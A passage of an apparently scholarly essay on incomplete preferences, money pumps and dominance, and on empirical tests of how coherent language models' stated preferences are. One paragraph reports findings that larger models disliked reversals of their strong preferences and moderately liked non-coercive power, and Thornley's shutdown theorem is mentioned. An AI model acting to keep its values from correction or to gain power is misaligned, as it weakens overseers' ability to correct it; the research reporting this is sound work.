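In the model that represents gaps with several utility functions, an agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. These preferences satisfy independence, but Lederman shows that they can have a strange consequence.

Suppose a shopper always wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for trading one for the other. The shopper has no preference between keeping what they have, (0, 0), and gaining four apples while losing two oranges, (4, −2). They also have no preference between (0, 0) and losing two apples while gaining four oranges, (−2, 4). An even gamble between these two trades yields an average of one extra apple and one extra orange, (1, 1). The shopper would prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0).

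Suppose one of the shopper's utility functions values an apple at 3 and an orange at 1, and the other does the reverse. The trade (4, −2) is then worth 10 under the first function and −2 under the second, while (−2, 4) is worth −2 under the first and 10 under the second. Each trade is better than (0, 0) under one function and worse under the other, but the gamble has an expected value of 4 under both. The shopper therefore prefers the gamble to (0, 0), although they know they won't prefer the trade they end up with to (0, 0).

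This violates a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance. If an agent prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When preferences are complete, Negative Dominance follows from a principle that almost everyone accepts: if no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of another, the first lottery isn't better.

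The obvious reply is that the shopper shouldn't have averaged apples and oranges together. But the conflict returns if the shopper averages only one fruit at a time:

1. An even gamble between gaining and losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and so is the same gamble with oranges. By independence, an even mixture of the two gambles is also as good as (0, 0). It gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) a 25% chance each.
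2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the new gamble is better than (0, 0).
3. Two of its outcomes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even gamble between them is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even gamble between (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).
4. By independence, the whole gamble is as good as an even gamble between (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which must therefore be better than (0, 0).

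Negative Dominance rules out that conclusion, so an agent with gaps on both kinds of trade can't satisfy both principles if it values gambles over a single fruit in this way. Lederman also proves a similar result with weaker assumptions, which allow the agent to be risk-averse rather than risk-neutral.

One response is to reject preferential gaps, and some philosophers will take the result as a further argument that rational preferences are complete. Another is to reject Negative Dominance, which fails in the usual models with several utility functions. Defenders of these models can say that the gamble is better at every exchange rate the shopper takes seriously, even if neither trade is better at all of them.

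Lederman explores the third option, weakening independence so that it applies only when the agent can compare all the outcomes involved. He proves that the weakened principle is consistent with Negative Dominance and with preferring any gamble that shifts probability towards better outcomes. In the theory he uses for the proof, though, a gamble on apples and a gamble on oranges can each be exactly as good as getting nothing while an even mixture of them is not. He also hasn't found a simple formula for the preferences the theory allows.

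Gaps and violations of independence may therefore occur together, and a theorem about agents with gaps can't assume full independence. Thornley's First Theorem on shutdown, for instance, uses a weaker condition. A tester who has used the sweetening test to find gaps on both trades can then offer the gamble itself. An agent that reliably takes it, even when it must pay a small fee, violates Negative Dominance. If the agent's choices stay split when the tester adds a small bonus to the gamble, and also when the tester instead adds the bonus to what the agent already has, then the agent has a gap between those two options too, and either independence or the one-fruit averaging has failed.

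## Dominance in single choices and in sequences

Dominance is easier to test than independence, because most pairs of gambles can't reveal a violation of independence. One option dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none, so a tester who knows what an agent wants more of also knows which option it should take.

### Dominance in a single choice

Option X statewise dominates option Y if X's outcome is at least as good as Y's in every state of the world, and better in at least one state that has some chance of occurring. Suppose a coin toss decides what two tickets pay. Ticket X pays £10 on heads and £5 on tails, and ticket Y pays £10 on heads and £4 on tails, so X dominates Y. To test whether an agent that wants money avoids dominated options, an experimenter only has to offer it both tickets, in both orders.

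First-order stochastic dominance ignores which state produces which payout. X stochastically dominates Y if, for every amount t,

P(X pays at least t) ≥ P(Y pays at least t),

and the inequality is strict for some t. If ticket Y paid £4 on heads and £10 on tails, it would beat X on tails, so neither ticket would statewise dominate the other. But X would still stochastically dominate Y. Both have a 50% chance of paying £10, and otherwise X pays £5 and Y pays £4.

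A good test makes the dominated option tempting. Suppose ticket X pays £10 if a die shows 1 or 2, £20 if it shows 3 or 4, and £31 if it shows 5 or 6, while ticket Y pays £20, £30 and £10 for the same rolls. Y pays more than X two-thirds of the time, but X dominates Y because its three payouts are the same except that the largest is £1 higher. An agent that always picks the lottery more likely to pay more, which is the rule behind Butler and Pogrebna's cycles, will take Y.

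Any agent that maximises expected utility and always wants more money will pass both tests, but so will many other agents. Someone who makes Allais's choices violates independence but not dominance, because neither option in either pair dominates the other.

Dominance can also expose violations of transitivity that don't involve a loop. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. The drinker is indifferent in the first two comparisons, so there is no loop of strict preferences to exploit. Now let a die decide the number of lumps:

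| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| H | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

F is better than G if the die shows 1 or 2 and equally good otherwise, so F statewise dominates G. In the same way, G dominates H, and H dominates F. A drinker who respects statewise dominance therefore strictly prefers F to G, G to H, and H to F, which is a loop. A drinker who is indifferent between the gambles because each gives every number of lumps a one-third chance violates statewise dominance.

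### Bets that lose whatever happens

Dominance can also test beliefs. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and treats probabilities as fair prices for bets. The forecaster will pay 60p each for two tickets, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the forecaster spends £1.20 to get £1 back. If each ticket's stake is its possible payout, the total stake is £2 and the guaranteed 20p loss is 0.1 per unit staked.

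The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who bets at their own probabilities is open to a sure loss, known as a Dutch book, if and only if those probabilities break the rules of probability theory. The size of the loss can also measure how badly they break them. The tester picks a stake sᵢ for each event i, positive to sell the forecaster a ticket and negative to buy one, and finds the largest profit that is certain in every state ω:

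max over s of min over ω of Σ sᵢ (pᵢ − 1ᵢ(ω)), with Σ |sᵢ| ≤ 1,

where pᵢ is the forecaster's probability and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in state ω and 0 if it doesn't. In the weather example, a stake of ½ on each ticket yields ½(0.6 − 1) + ½(0.6 − 0) = 0.1, rain or shine. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces measures of this kind to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002, and credits De Bona and Finger with showing that they coincide with measures of how far a set of probabilities is from a coherent one. Here, both probabilities would have to move by 0.1, to 0.5.

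Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against language models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found that the forecasts were substantially incoherent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the context could make the incoherence ten times worse. The method doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it also works for future events.

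Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a different measure, in which prices move against the trader as the trader bets. If a model gives an event probability p and its negation probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log( √(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q) ).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have a score of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the threshold for failing a check. The weather forecaster's 0.6 and 0.6 have a score of 0.04. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are 0.1 away from adding up to 1, just like 0.5 and 0.6, but their score is 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

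Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One tested whether a model's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q given P, equalled its probability for both. More consistent models also forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, though other checks predicted accuracy poorly. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent. It improved on the checks it was built to pass but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of forecasting well.

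Both studies calculated profits from stated probabilities, and no model actually lost a bet. Paleka and colleagues also asked each question separately, so a model that had said 0.6 for rain couldn't take that into account when asked about no rain. If someone offered it both tickets in one conversation, it might notice that only one could pay. Whether an agent can remember its earlier answers matters even more for money pumps.

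### A pump that permits a loss and one that forces it

The simplest money pump for incomplete preferences has two steps. Let A be a job in law, A− the same job with £100 less pay, and B a job in music. A student prefers A to A− but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. The student starts with A.

1. The student can keep A or swap it for B.
2. If the student swapped, they can keep B or swap it for A−.

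The student may swap A for B, since they don't prefer A to B, and may then swap B for A−, since they don't prefer B to A−. If they make both swaps, they have the law job with £100 less pay, although they could have kept the full salary. A student who tosses a coin at each step will make both swaps a quarter of the time.

But nothing in the student's preferences requires either swap. The pump is non-forcing, which means that it permits a loss without compelling one. The professor with cyclic preferences is in a worse position. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that compels a loss. The professor has the full professorship and prefers it to the associate one, the associate one to the assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one. The dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

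1. Pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. Take the associate professorship.
3. Take the assistant professorship.

The professor reasons backwards from the third offer, where they would take the assistant professorship. At the second offer, they would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and would take the associate one. So at the first offer, the real choice is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, and the professor pays the $20. Refusing all three offers would have left them with the full professorship for free.

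### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley replies to the two-step pump with a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. If the student gives up A for B, the rule excludes A−, so the student keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against any of the student's preferences, because the student never preferred A− to B.

Thornley argues that the same holds in any sequence of choices, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can work backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule excludes Y, so the agent must take Z. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But then X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, so by transitivity X is better than Z. Both later options were therefore worse than X, and an agent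 that looked ahead would have kept X.

The proof does need transitivity. Take the student who prefers law to teaching and teaching to music but has a gap between law and music. If this student turns down law and then has to choose between teaching and music, the rule excludes teaching because it is worse than law, so the student has to take music despite preferring teaching. The professor has the same problem. At the dean's third offer, the rule excludes the assistant professorship because it is worse than the associate one, which the professor has just turned down. The rule saves the professor $20, but only by making them refuse a job they prefer to the one they have.

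Knowing the offers in advance matters less. If strict preferences are transitive, the rule never excludes an option while allowing a worse one, so an unexpected change in the offers can at worst leave no option that the rule allows. For example, a student who gives up A for B might find that the music job is gone and only law jobs remain, at £100 or £200 less. The student would then be worse off than at the start, but because of bad luck rather than the structure of their preferences.

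Gustafsson objects to the rule itself. When the student chooses between B and A−, the loss of A is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should matter. The mistake must therefore be the first swap, and whether that swap was a mistake can't depend on what the student does later. So a rational student would refuse the first swap, even if they would have kept B afterward.

That principle of precaution protects the student from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build one that forces a loss. The student starts with the law job at full pay, and accepting any of the first three offers ends the trading:

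1. Keep the law job with £100 less pay.
2. Keep the law job with £200 less pay.
3. Take the music job.
4. Take the music job with £100 less pay, or keep the law job at full pay.

At the fourth offer, the student might choose either job. Refusing music at the third offer therefore risks ending up with the worse-paid version of it and can't lead to anything the student prefers to music, so a cautious student takes music. At the second offer, the student might take either the £200 cut or music. Continuing past the first offer therefore risks the £200 cut and can't lead to anything the student prefers to the £100 cut, so the cautious student accepts the £100 cut, even though refusing every change would have kept their full salary.

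Thornley's rule blocks this pump too. A student who refuses the £100 cut can't later accept the £200 cut, and one who refuses music can't later take it with lower pay, so the student has no bad later choice to guard against. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to stick to a plan, unless one prefers to abandon it, would block the argument. But he sees no reason for such a requirement, because the student's only reason to plan against the worse-paid music job was that the better-paid one was available, and it is no longer available by the fourth offer.

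*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's argument treats agents as if they had no memory. Gustafsson does allow them to remember the options they turned down, but argues that these shouldn't affect their choice. That may be right about rationality, but the coherence argument depends on a prediction about AI systems. Developers could build Thornley's rule into a system, or training could produce it. An agent with transitive preferences would lose nothing by following the rule, so pressure to avoid losses could lead to it just as well as to complete preferences.

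### Avoiding forced losses and taking sure gains

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes unexploitable agents from opportunistic ones. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. The student who chooses by coin toss in the two-step pump is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

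Petersen proves that an agent facing no uncertainty is unexploitable, even if it never looks ahead, as long as its preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. This condition is weaker than transitivity, and agents with gaps can satisfy it. The result is compatible with Gustafsson's pump because the two use different ideas of what forces an agent's choice. In Gustafsson's pump, the student accepts the £100 cut because of the principle of precaution. A student who only compared each offer with their current job would refuse the cut, because they prefer full pay.

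To make agents opportunistic as well, Petersen adapts a rule called strong maximality. The agent removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as one it has removed. Petersen's version, dynamic strong maximality, applies this rule to whole plans. Among the plans still acceptable, the agent also avoids any that was worse than one available earlier. In the two-step pump, both B and A− are acceptable at the second step, but A− is worse than A, which was available at the start, so the agent keeps B. The student who prefers law to teaching and teaching to music would choose law straight away, because each of the other options is worse than something else.

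Without uncertainty, an agent that follows this rule never ends up with a dominated result, whether it makes a new plan at every step or works backwards from the end. Working backwards with ordinary strong maximality doesn't guarantee this. With uncertainty, an agent that follows the rule and makes a new plan at every step avoids dominated results if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If it works backwards instead, it avoids them even when the probability does depend on those plans.

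Petersen was replying to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. Their worry is serious when agents face uncertainty. The shopper from the earlier example prefers an even gamble between two trades of apples and oranges to keeping what they have, but doesn't prefer either trade on its own. If a coin toss decides which trade the shopper is offered, they may refuse whichever one comes up, even though they prefer a plan of accepting either trade over a plan of refusing both.

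Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the shopper never ends up with something worse than a trade they refused. Petersen's rule does, because it compares plans before the coin lands. Under it, the shopper may accept one or both trades but not refuse both. Petersen also considers whether such agents come to act as if their preferences were complete once they have chosen a plan, a question that matters mainly for shutdown.

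Some arguments against gaps don't involve sequences, so a defender of gaps can't answer them by having the agent remember past offers. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears combine Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With a few further assumptions, they derive a contradiction from many forms of incompleteness. Their argument gives little reason to expect AI systems to have complete preferences, because it is about what is good for people and a defender of gaps can still reject Negative Dominance.

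### A pump for agents with complete preferences

Complete and transitive preferences don't guarantee that an agent avoids dominated choices either. Many people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they prefer bets with known odds. Suppose one urn is half red and half black, and another has an unknown mixture. An ambiguity-averse person may prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning color is red or black. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows that such a person will pay to avoid free information.

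Suppose the person will learn whether the balls drawn from the two urns have the same colour. If the colours match, the two bets on red are equivalent, and so are the two bets on black. If the colours differ, a bet on either colour from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on the other colour from the unknown urn does. The person must then either prefer the unknown urn's red bet to the known urn's, or like the unknown urn's black bet at least as much as the known urn's. So for at least one colour, the person's preference for the known urn will disappear whatever they learn.

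Next, the person receives a ticket on that colour from the known urn, with a small fee attached. They know that after the news they would swap it for the unknown urn's ticket, which has no fee. They don't want that swap now, so they pay a second fee to stop the trading before the news arrives. They could have kept the original ticket without paying the second fee by refusing every swap.

Elga and Gustafsson assume only limited foresight, in which agents trust themselves to choose rationally as long as they haven't yet chosen irrationally. An agent could still escape by sticking to a plan to refuse every swap. But after the news, it would have to turn down a ticket it prefers, whereas the student with a gap can follow Thornley's rule without going against any preference.

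### How to run a sequential test

A money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows in advance which offers are coming. Gustafsson notes that losing money to someone who knows more needn't be irrational. A tester should therefore vary what the agent knows as well as what it remembers.

The tester takes two options, A and B, for which a sweetening test has shown a gap, checks that the agent reliably prefers A to A−, and then runs the two-step pump in four versions. The table shows how often different agents would end up with A− if they choose each option equally often whenever neither their preferences nor their rule settles the choice.

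| Agent | Knows the offers, remembers | Doesn't know, remembers | Knows the offers, forgets | Doesn't know, forgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap, no rule | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gap, follows Thornley's rule | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Gap, follows Gustafsson's precaution | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

A language model "forgets" if the tester makes the second offer in a new conversation. This offer should mention only the options still available, because describing the whole sequence would reveal what the model had turned down. An indifferent agent that makes errors on 2% of its clear choices would lose about 1% of the time, so 100 runs of each version should be enough to tell a loss rate of 0% from one of 25%. The tester should also report how often the agent makes the first swap, since an agent that always keeps what it has will never lose.

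If a model loses even when it knows and remembers the offers, the tester can present the same outcomes as a single choice between three plans: never swap, swap once or swap twice. A model that chooses to swap twice has failed a simple test of dominance. If it avoids this plan but still ends up with A− when choosing step by step, its preferences are good enough to avoid the loss, but it doesn't look ahead or doesn't follow its plan.

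Cyclic preferences need a different comparison, because foresight can make an agent that has them lose more money. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, a professor who doesn't look ahead refuses to pay $20 for a job they already have, refuses the associate professorship and then takes the assistant one. They lose nothing, whereas a professor with foresight pays. In the dean's original series of swaps, the professor without foresight pays and the one with foresight doesn't. If a model loses money in only one of the two pumps, the result shows both that its preferences are cyclic and how it plans. An agent without cyclic preferences should lose money in neither, apart from occasional errors.

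### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The coherence argument also assumes that advanced systems won't remain exploitable. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers the strongest argument for this assumption: developers and AI systems themselves will put great effort into making AI more competent, and market selection will also push strongly in that direction. Bales agrees that this should make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will make them immune.

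Immunity is useful only against people who know about a flaw in a system's preferences, want to exploit it and can do so. Such people often have other methods that coherent preferences don't protect against, such as lying, as fraudsters do, or profiting from knowing more, as skilled investors do.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent removing every inconsistency could instead go into, say, improving a system's financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility exactly also becomes computationally intractable if the system describes the world in enough detail. And a system with cyclic preferences may have reason not to give its successor transitive ones. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a transitive successor must lack at least one of those preferences. A successor that prefers A to C might pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

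The benefits may be larger for language models than for people, though. Anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions to find an inconsistency and try a trade repeatedly on fresh copies that don't remember the last attempt. Bales also allows that an adversary with access to a system's source code might exploit it more easily.

Bales doesn't rely on Thornley's defence of gaps, and suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how AI systems behave. He concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will push systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. If he is right, a tester should find that a model loses less often in trades like those it meets in use than in equally simple trades involving unfamiliar goods.

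## Degrees of coherence found in language models

If Bales is right, AI systems will be more coherent in some situations than in others. Coherence can also vary in how often a system violates a condition, how large the violations are, how many options the coherence covers, and whether the preferences that a test measures guide what the system does.

Suppose a company asks two purchasing programs 1,000 questions each about which of two office supplies they prefer, and then gives each a budget:

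| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict its own ranking | 100 | 5 |
| Typical difference in value when this happens | 10p | £400 |
| What it can rank consistently | office supplies | everything the company buys |
| What it buys | whatever it ranks highest | whatever comes first in the catalogue |

Program B contradicts itself less often than Program A and can rank more things. But A's contradictions add up to £10, compared with £2,000 for B, and the company can tell from A's ranking what A will buy. A single coherence score would hide these differences. Most studies of language models measure how often a condition fails, so B would score better on their measures.

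### Utilities fitted to stated choices

The best-known evidence that language models are coherent comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They tested 23 models, 18 with public weights and five proprietary. The models compared pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The set makes 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose the ones that would be most informative about the models' utilities.

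Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models with higher scores were more decisive, and a fitted utility scale predicted their held-out choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads were cyclic, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Low decisiveness could reflect either gaps or ties, but the other two results are good evidence that larger models violate transitivity less often, at least in what they say they prefer.

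They also tested gambles. Some gave the probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and others left the model to work them out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In both cases, the gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in more capable models.

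This isn't quite a test of independence, because the fitted utilities don't come from gambles. In the Thurstone model, the distance between two outcomes depends on how reliably the language model chooses between them. Suppose a language model's fitted utilities are 0 for a town losing its library and swimming pool, 1 for keeping only the library and 2 for keeping both. To pass the test, the model must be indifferent between keeping only the library for certain and an even chance of keeping both or losing both. A model that accepted the gamble only if the chance of keeping both was at least 70% would fail, yet it could satisfy independence with a different utility scale. A small average gap could also hide Allais's pattern, which appears only in carefully chosen gambles.

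Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value things as means. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting points and two endings. For example, one starting point might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other only 20%. Larger models' utilities for the starting points fitted these chances better. The pattern disappeared when they substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models weren't just rating how pleasant each starting point sounded.

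*Utility Engineering* also tested free-form decisions, with questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as fitted to their paired comparisons, more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, given how many paintings they could choose from. But the result may partly reflect fame, since a famous painting is likely both to win paired comparisons and to come to mind first. The test also only requires a model to name a painting, not to act to save it.

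Some of the preferences concern power and correction. Larger models disliked outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Models moderately liked non-coercive power, regardless of scale. Mazeika and colleagues also presented models with futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences relative to its weak ones. The researchers note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

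### What changes when the questions change

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates from the fitted utilities and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same set of countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it valued lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral answer.

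Mazeika and colleagues' method of calculating exchange rates can make a modest preference look extreme. They fit the utility of saving N lives as a·ln(N) + b. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. When a is 0.3 and b₁ − b₂ is 0.7, the exchange rate is about ten to one. But if each option's utility has a variance of 0.5, a language model with these utilities would choose to save one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 76% of the time. The exchange rate is high mainly because a is small, meaning that the model's utility rises slowly with the number of lives saved.

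The neutral answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o may be indifferent, or its training may have taught it to answer any question about nationality neutrally. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. A sweetening test would help. If GPT-4o is indifferent between one life in each country, it should no longer be neutral between one life in Japan and two in the United States. If it stays neutral, it has either a preferential gap or a habit of avoiding the question.

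In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object more generally that forced choices mix genuine preferences with other influences on the answer. Mazeika and colleagues' results held up when the form of the prompt changed, but according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model's deployment setting can still reshape its preferences.

Ajayi and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on weaker and stronger versions of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. The table shows how often a model chose each stronger version at least as often as the weaker ones, across all seven versions of an outcome.

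| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Larger models didn't always do better, since Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability.

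These scores make the models look less consistent than they are, because one small reversal among seven versions counts as a failure. If reversals were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps from the weakest version to the strongest, a score of 58.6% would mean a reversal at about 8.5% of steps, and 74.3% would mean one at about 5%. The score also ignores the size of reversals, so a drop from 50% to 45% counts as much as a drop from 50% to zero. Mini's lead may partly be an artefact, since an agent that always picks A would score 100%.

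The results of Mazeika and colleagues and those of Ajayi and colleagues are compatible. Most pairs from Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 varied outcomes are far apart in value, so a utility scale can predict most choices between them even if it often gets the close ones wrong. Ajayi and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that were close in value. They also compared models within one family, while Mazeika and colleagues found their trend across models that differ in training as well as size.

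Coherence also seems to depend on what the choices are about. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck used trade-offs specific to AI and found that most models lacked a unified set of preferences. Such trade-offs are closer to the subject of the shutdown predictions than trade-offs about parrots and paintings are.

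### Scoring the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* tests each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom separately. Models can answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | An undecided answer, or a choice that changes with the order |
| Transitivity | Which of two acts is morally better, for each pair from a set of three | Answers that don't fit together, such as a cycle |
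| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | More than one switch between the certain $20 and the gamble |
| Independence | Two lotteries, then the same two mixed with a third | A reversed preference |

This completeness test would count GPT-4o's answers about $3,000 and a car as a violation, whereas Mazeika and colleagues read them as indifference.

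The transitivity score should be compared with the score of a model that answers at random. Three questions with three possible answers each give 27 patterns, of which only two are loops of strict preference. If the test counts only those loops as violations, the random model will score 93%. If it counts every violation of transitivity, 13 patterns pass and the random model will score 48%.

The continuity test detects an agent that accepts a gamble and then rejects one with better odds. Like any finite test, it can't detect the behaviour that the axiom rules out. An agent that refuses any risk of ending up with $10, for example, takes the gamble only when p is 100, so it switches once and passes. Like the independence questions, the continuity questions tell the model to maximise its money.

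Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. Some of this gain probably comes from better arithmetic, because a model that writes out its expected value calculations makes fewer mistakes about money. But better arithmetic can't account for much of the similar gain that Ajayi and colleagues found, since most of their questions required no calculation.

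A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its answer. When *Sparks of Rationality* offered Alibaba's Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, the model reasoned that it couldn't receive money and that the correct answer was probably "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30.

A model that scores well on these tests can still be exploited elsewhere. *Sparks of Rationality* looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, which mostly maximised expected winnings when it reasoned about gambles with known odds. But the model asked less to sell an object than it would pay to buy it. If it traded at those prices, someone could buy a mug from it and sell the mug back at a profit. The model also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones (ambiguity aversion), which could expose it to Elga and Gustafsson's money pump.

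Emotional prompts reduced compliance with the axioms only slightly but changed the models' preferences much more. Qwen3-4B stopped gambling altogether when told to act mildly afraid. Refusing every gamble is consistent, so a model can be coherent within each setting and still have different preferences across settings.

### Preferences read from a single token

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures a model's first response, before reasoning can correct it. The prompt for each choice between investments ended with "I choose Option", and the model supplied one letter. The study read the probability of each letter directly for the seven models with public weights, and estimated it for most of the proprietary models by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

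It then calculated six scores for each model:

| Score | What earns a 1 | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Putting all probability on the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Giving two identical investments equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Ranking X above Z after ranking X above Y and Y above Z | 0.857–1.000 |
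| Continuity | Passing through even odds as one investment gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds after a clearly worse third option appears | 0.122–0.920 |

The completeness score measures whether a model answers in the right format. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on tokens outside that format, so its low score is not evidence for or against preferential gaps.

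The monotonicity result is stronger. Whenever one investment was better on both measures, every model favoured it. This is a form of dominance, but an easy one to satisfy, because the prompt states both numbers.

For transitivity, the study scores only cases where the first two answers form a chain, such as preferring A to B and B to C. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, so even the lowest score, from Claude 4.5 Haiku, is well above chance. The continuity score is less informative. A model whose probability of choosing an option jumped from 1% to 99% after a tiny improvement in that option would get a perfect score, although a continuity test should detect such a jump.

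The low reflexivity scores support Mazeika and colleagues' reading of GPT-4o. It scored 0.009, meaning it nearly always chose the same letter when the two investments were identical. A sensible agent would be indifferent between identical investments, so GPT-4o uses position to settle at least some real ties. Picking a letter does no harm in such cases. To keep position from affecting the other scores, the study swapped the labels and averaged the results, or used a similar correction for three options.

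The rule for sampling a token has the form of a random utility model whatever the token is about, so the mathematics alone doesn't make these probabilities preferences. The same rule would assign a "utility" to completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The letter scores could count as preferences because they fit one stable scale across many different questions. The study also has to assume that a given difference in value moves the scores by the same amount in every prompt. Since it measures only the model's default before any reasoning, the results may not carry over to a system that thinks at length before it acts.

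Within those limits, the models' attitudes to risk were fairly orderly. The study gives each investment the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, but β varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

Suppose one investment returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. For Qwen3-8B, the safer one is worth 6 − 0.0031 × 261 = 5.2 and the riskier one 12 − 0.0031 × 1,044 = 8.8. For Ministral, the values are 3.0 and 0.1, so the two models rank the investments in opposite orders. Given how strongly each model responds to differences in value, Qwen should choose the riskier investment about 75% of the time, and Ministral the safer one about 57% of the time. Two models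 can therefore be about equally transitive but have different preferences, and one model's preferences can be much weaker than the other's.

Developers can also change these preferences. After fine-tuning towards a β of 0.0045, Llama 3.1 8B had a measured β of 0.00456 on new questions. Its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to 0.987, but transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and the score for irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.920 to 0.800. Fine-tuning towards near-neutrality about risk raised all three scores. This supports Grace's point that developers can make a system more consistent, though the fine-tuning used the particular kind of choice in question and didn't always improve every score.

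### Whether measured preferences guide action

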